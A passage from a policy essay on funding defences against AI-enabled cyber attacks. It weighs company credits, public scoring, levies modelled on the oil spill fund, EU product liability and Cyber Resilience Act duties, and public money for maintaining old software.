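| General taxation | No | No | Yes | Depends on the budget |

### Credits and cash

Anthropic's help for defenders in April consisted mostly of credits for using its own models. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million of the cash for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security bodies, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. OpenAI has also promised $10 million in credits for cyber defence.

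Anthropic's $4 million in cash would pay about 27 security engineers for a year at $150,000 each. Split equally among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, the money would come to less than $5,900 per project. The credits have a far higher face value, but a maintainer who is short of time can't use them to pay someone else to help.

Suppose a maintainer has 20 hours a week for a project and receives ten security reports a week, each of which takes three hours. She is ten hours short. If credits let her use a model that cuts the work to two hours a report, she can keep up. But if credits also let other people search the same code and the number of reports doubles, she needs 40 hours and is 20 hours short. Cash to hire a colleague for another 20 hours a week would have covered the original workload without a model, and with the model the two of them could handle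 the doubled load.

Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people running identical AI tools kept sending in duplicate findings. Giving credits to many searchers can therefore mean paying several times for one discovery, and a maintainer has to read every copy. Even rich organisations have trouble dealing with the flaws AI finds. A security chief at Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

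Credits can help, as curl's fixes show. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, was sceptical at first but came to find some AI-written patches "pretty good". The foundation received part of Anthropic's cash, which gave Zemlin a reason to be positive. But he is right that free access matters to projects that could never have bought it.

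The PHP Foundation needs people more than it needs AI models. Its only full-time employee is its executive director, Elizabeth Barron. She called it under-funded in an interview published days after the October emergency in The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). *PHP Foundation* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, adds that 14 part-time contractors and an unpaid board do the rest of the work, and that all the money comes from donations and grants. Paying the contractors for more hours would require cash.

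In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience". It didn't specify how it would divide the money between them or when it would spend it. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can spend on protection against AI depends on how well OpenAI does.

Other companies have organised repairs among themselves. Poireault counts five such coalitions announced within about two months, led respectively by IBM and Red Hat, Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, a financial-industry forum and Nvidia. IBM and Red Hat's project, Lightwell, is backed by $5 billion, but its stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers, which are unlikely to include a village water utility.

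The main advantage of gifts is speed, since Anthropic could announce its cash and its model on the same day. Their main weakness is that the developers who cause the harm may not be the ones who pay. A developer can give nothing or stop giving at any time, and the amount doesn't depend on how much harm its models do. A gift also gives a developer no new reason to maintain its safeguards, because it costs the same whether they are good or bad.

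### Scoring companies in public

Companies might contribute more, and more usefully, if outsiders could compare their contributions. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare them. It adapts a framework for rating countries, which other researchers designed and tried on Australia, to assess companies that provide AI agents to customers.

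Simons and colleagues look at how a company affects society's vulnerability, ability to cope, and ability to adapt. A company adds to vulnerability as its product spreads and essential services come to depend on it. It helps society cope if it gives customers tools for noticing failures and supports them after an incident. It helps society adapt if it tests its products thoroughly, publishes what went wrong, and discourages their use in critical settings. The researchers tried this method on Microsoft's public documents.

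They agree with part of the critics' complaint. They write that technology companies have used "resilience" in promotional material and to argue against regulation, and that using the word can shift responsibility to people further down the chain, who are then told to adjust. They propose defining the term and measuring each company against that definition.

Public documents are weak evidence, because a company with a good communications department can produce excellent ones while its customers struggle. Scores for the companies that train models could draw on harder numbers, at least for software. Anthropic's dashboard, for example, shows that by November it had sent 63 per cent of its reports without an outside check. But Anthropic publishes more of these figures than its rivals do, so anyone scoring carelessly would mark down the most open company without assessing the others.

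A score also raises no money. It could still decide who pays how much, if a government used it to set a levy.

### Levies on AI companies

A levy applies even to developers that would never donate. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include cyber attacks among the costs that AI companies may impose on others. They argue that models that make hacking easier leave victims and institutions with losses from attacks, legal burdens, and the cost of insurance and future hardening, and that developers don't fully count these costs when they decide on a release. They say a tax could discourage a harmful activity by putting a price on it, pay for public oversight, or move money to the people who bear the costs.

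The first purpose goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used factory smoke as an example. The ideal tax on each unit of smoke equals the harm that an extra unit does, so the factory owner has to consider the damage to the neighbours' washing. A government would have trouble finding a similar unit to tax for hacking, because a few thousand words that a model writes for a criminal might shut down a hospital, while a million that it writes for a novelist would do no such harm. Faivre and Cen add that it is hard to forecast which abilities attackers will exploit, so the government wouldn't know the right rate either.

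It would have to tax something else that it can measure, and each candidate has a gap:

- A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is simple to collect from paying customers. It misses the training of new models and can miss a company's own use of them.
- A tax on bought computing power covers training too, but large companies can avoid it by building their own data centres.
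- Electricity meters cover nearly everything in a data centre, including work that has nothing to do with AI, and the company can move the centre to another country.
- A tax on unusually high profits takes money from the companies that gain most. It treats a careful company and a careless one alike.

Faivre and Cen think a tax on excess profits may suit the risks from the largest models, where harm is hard to trace to any one use. They don't favour one instrument over the others.

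In the invented example of an attack that would do $100 million of harm, the public paid $10 million for hardening. The developer's own costs were then $4.9 million with safeguards and $3.6 million without, so it dropped them. A flat levy that made the developer pay for the hardening would raise these costs to $14.9 million and $13.6 million, so the developer would still drop its safeguards. The public would save $10 million, but the chance of an attack would stay at 12 per cent.

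Suppose instead that a developer with good safeguards pays a levy of only $8 million. Its costs are then $12.9 million with safeguards and $13.6 million without, so it keeps them, and the chance of an attack falls to 3 per cent. Any discount above $1.3 million would have the same effect. Faivre and Cen discuss such discounts for systems that pass safety tests, and warn that companies may learn to pass the tests while changing little else. A body like the British AI Security Institute would have to set the tests and change them often.

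American law on oil spills combines a tax on oil companies with liability for the company that causes a spill. The tax, a few cents on each barrel, has largely financed the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress put to use in 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. A company that spills oil has to pay for the clean-up, usually up to a limit. If that company is unknown, or can't or won't pay, the fund pays and the government tries to recover the money afterwards. For emergencies, the government can draw up to $50 million a year from the fund without waiting for Congress.

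A similar fund would help with the biggest obstacle to making developers pay for misuse, which is that a hospital usually can't tell which model a criminal used. A town with oil on its beach doesn't need to identify the ship before the clean-up starts, but it does know that the substance is oil. An AI fund would have to decide whether AI had played any part in a break-in. Criminals broke into hospitals long before they had AI models, and victims would have an incentive to blame AI.

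The fund could avoid that argument by paying for prevention instead of damage. It could, for instance, pay for an engineer shared by several small utilities, or for more hours from PHP's contractors. Paying $20,000 to each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States would cost $1 billion, or 1 per cent of $100 billion in sales. Companies would notice a levy of that size, but they could pass part of it on to AI customers, and charging those customers is not obviously unfair.

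Faivre and Cen point to fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law listed the types of tobacco product whose makers had to pay, so e-cigarette makers still paid nothing for years after the FDA began regulating their products in 2016. A law that defined an AI developer by the size of its training runs could become outdated just as quickly.

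Open-weight models are harder to tax than e-cigarettes. Their developers may give them away, so a sales tax raises little, and people who run them on their own computers pay only for electricity. Faivre and Cen mention that a government might choose to exempt open-weight models from a tax aimed at profit. That exemption would cover models such as GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's researchers could usually bypass that model's safeguards against hacking. Small developers have a better case for an exemption because their models rarely change what attackers can do, though a small firm that adapts a powerful open-weight model might be an exception.

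A levy also takes time. The US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, which makes a levy easier to enact than most regulation. But none of the national proposals that Faivre and Cen describe is mainly about hardening. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Unless the law reserves the money for hardening, a future Congress can spend it on something else. AI companies, which have more lawyers than village water boards do, would also lobby over the details.

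### Making companies liable

Liability could be more precise than a levy, since a company would pay only for the harm it caused. It would also reward good safeguards without anyone having to design a levy discount. The European Union is about to extend liability for software, though mostly not to the companies that critics of hardening have in mind.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), issued in May,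 corrected the start date, so the new rules cover products that first reach the market after 8 December. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network and switch off its systems, and a patient is harmed. The hospital itself gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only people, not organisations. Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI for the same reason. The directive also excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and purely financial losses. An organisation can still sue under its country's ordinary law, but it will usually have to prove that the developer was at fault.

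The patient has a better claim, but probably against the maker of the hospital's software rather than the AI developer, which the critics want to pay. If a flaw made the software less safe than the public could expect, its maker has to compensate the patient, and the criminals' part in the attack doesn't reduce the amount. To claim from the AI developer, the patient would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury. A court can relax the standard of proof when a case is technically very complex, and the patient wouldn't need to explain how the model works, but they would still have to know which model the criminals used.

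The directive also judges a product's safety partly by how people can be expected to use it. Its examples of misuse that a manufacturer should foresee include misuse by children and by users who lose concentration. A criminal who works hard to get around a model's refusals differs from these users, and a court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to a model that resists him.

The directive mainly moves costs to the makers of vulnerable software. That is fair for many old bugs, because those makers introduced them. It could also move costs to infrastructure operators, because it counts water and electricity as products. If hackers changed the chemical dosing at a treatment works and the water made people ill, the utility might have to compensate its customers even though the hackers caused the harm. Critics who worry that hardening shifts responsibility to utilities have as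 much reason to examine this rule as any open letter.

AI may raise the standard for software makers too. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect, and it keeps control for as long as it can send out updates. Once a widely available model can find a flaw in an afternoon, the maker will struggle to argue that the flaw was undiscoverable. The maker is also liable if it fails to supply a necessary security update, but not if the owner fails to install one it supplied.

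All this does little for the pumps already in use, because the new rules don't apply to products that reached the market before the cut-off. Claims also normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, so a controller installed in 2005 is excluded for both reasons.

The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so nobody can use it to sue FFmpeg's volunteers over a flaw. A company that builds their code into a product it sells is liable for the flaw instead. This liability gives companies that depend on curl a financial reason to help repair it, which Stenberg's appeals have not given them.

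Liability for open-weight models depends on why the developer released the weights. The exclusion from liability doesn't cover commercial activity, which can include supplying something free of charge. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid service might therefore be liable, while a university might not. A foreign company with no importer or representative in Europe would be hard to pursue, whatever its reason for releasing the weights.

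Small firms have the opposite problem: they are easy to find but can't afford a large claim. The directive allows no financial ceiling on liability. Januschewsky, who has worked in communications since 1989 and builds apps with Anthropic's coding tool, thinks the new rules matter more to one-person firms and small businesses than the EU's AI Act does. If an AI model wrote an app, the person who prompted it may be the first to face a claim from an injured customer. Small software makers can get larger companies that use their code to agree not to recover compensation from them, but injured people can still bring claims against the small firms.

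In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. The directive would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove that a careless AI developer had caused their loss. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, after a summer in which AI agents had caused harm even during testing. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". However, an exploded charger can be traced to its maker, while a hospital rarely has comparable evidence after an attack.

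### Duties before anything goes wrong

Europe's other new law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It requires makers of products with digital parts to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates for as long as they support the product. A maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainers and share the code for any fix it writes. This is close to what FFmpeg's developers wanted from Google. As adopted in 2024, the Act required makers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers were already using. Most other duties were to apply from 11 December 2027.

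The Act gives lighter duties to open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects over the long term. The PHP Foundation could well be one. According to Springlex's copy of the text, stewards have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using only to the extent that the stewards help develop the product. Even these duties take work, and the Act provides no money for it.

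Maintainers also have to work out which rules apply to them. In *Open source and AI*, inno3 compares three European laws and finds that each has a different test for exempting open source. The exemption depends on commercial activity in the Cyber Resilience Act, on the licence and publication in the AI Act, and on free supply in the product liability directive. A volunteer who takes donations and publishes a small AI model alongside a program could be treated differently under each law.

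The Biden administration proposed something similar for the United States in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which aimed to move the burden of security from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to bear it. The administration asked Congress to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, to stop them from contracting out of that liability, and to protect companies that followed good practice. Congress passed no such law while Biden was in office. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a Biden plan that would have made the government's software suppliers submit evidence of secure development.

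The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* applies the same principle to AI. It would place liability mainly on the developers of the riskiest systems, because they can prevent harm at the least cost to society. It counts helping someone break the law as a possible harm. Small businesses that only use AI would be exempt, but small developers wouldn't. If a developer tested its system and published the risks, courts would have to presume that it had taken reasonable care until the victim proved otherwise.

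This presumption makes the rules predictable for developers, but it weakens the proposal as a way to pay for hardening, because a developer that completed the required steps, like Shavell's careful driver, would usually not have to pay for the harm it caused. The framework also takes its definition of the most capable models from an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

Even with perfect laws, liability is slow. Courts award damages after a trial, which is too late to fund a patch that was needed before the attack. The threat of damages may persuade a software company to hire more engineers straight away, but it doesn't help a utility that needs an engineer this year.

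### Public money and old software

Some hardening will depend on taxpayers because nobody else has enough reason to pay. Economists call something a public good if its supplier can't easily exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Secure open-source software is a good example. If 1,000 companies would each gain $2,000 a year from an engineer who costs $150,000, they would gain $2 million together, but no single company would hire the engineer, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. A government can tax all of them to fund the work.

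The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, and leaves governments to decide "whether or how" to fund them. Simons and colleagues adopt its argument that each organisation invests too little in resilience because the benefits are spread so widely.

Not all hardening is a public good. Patching a water utility's pump mostly protects its customers, who can pay for it through their bills. The argument for helping a village of 500 pay is that security costs far more per person there than in a city, and that its residents did nothing to increase the danger. Sewage testing is closer to a pure public good, because an early warning of an outbreak in London helps people in Manchester who paid nothing towards it.

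General taxation is easy to administer because the tax offices already exist. But someone who has never used an AI model pays the same as someone who runs a company on one, and developers have no more reason than before to take care. A levy that recovered part of the cost would reduce both problems.

The hardest case is software that no longer earns its maker anything. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin discussed it in *Who Pays?* (2017), days after a ransomware attack disrupted British hospitals. Zeynep Tufekci had argued in the New York Times that Microsoft and other technology companies should pay to keep old systems safe. In Bellovin's account, a company recovers the fixed cost of developing a product through its price. After the first few years, support adds a further cost every year, and nobody has agreed how many years support should continue.

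As a hypothetical example, if support costs $1 million a year and the company has sold 10,000 machines, five years of support adds $500 to the price of each machine, and thirty years adds $3,000. A desktop computer might last five or six years, but a hospital's MRI scanner and a water utility's controllers have to work for many more.

Bellovin saw problems with each possible payer. Microsoft could afford the bill, but a small company might not, and it might have disappeared by the time anyone found the flaw. Taxpayers could pay, since society bears the damage. A "software superfund" modelled on the American fund for cleaning up toxic waste could also pay, but he didn't know whom to tax for it. The American fund is an imperfect model, because Congress let the special taxes behind it lapse at the end of 1995 and didn't restore them until the 2020s, and general taxpayers covered much of the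 gap.

Bellovin also noticed that money alone isn't enough to get old software repaired. An outsider needs the source code, the documentation and the exact set of tools that turns the code into a working program, so he suggested that companies deposit all of these with an independent agent. AI has made part of this easier since 2017, because a model can now read unfamiliar code quickly and propose a patch. But it can't patch a program if nobody kept the code, and it can't test the patch on a pump that a village can't switch off. Requiring companies to deposit the code when a product goes on sale would cost little, and it would help whoever ended up paying for the repairs.

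His remaining option was insurance. If the law made software companies liable for some years after a sale, they would buy insurance, and the premiums would put a price on the risk. The research firm Forrester expects insurers to shift risk onto customers too, by refusing to cover attacks through AI-discovered flaws that the customer didn't fix within a set time. A utility that can stop its pumps only twice a year to install fixes would then lose its cover when it was most exposed.

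The American government has started to coordinate repairs, though not to pay for them. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department are among those due to take part. Poireault quotes a promise that it will receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed "using the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". CISA has about a third fewer staff than before the cuts.
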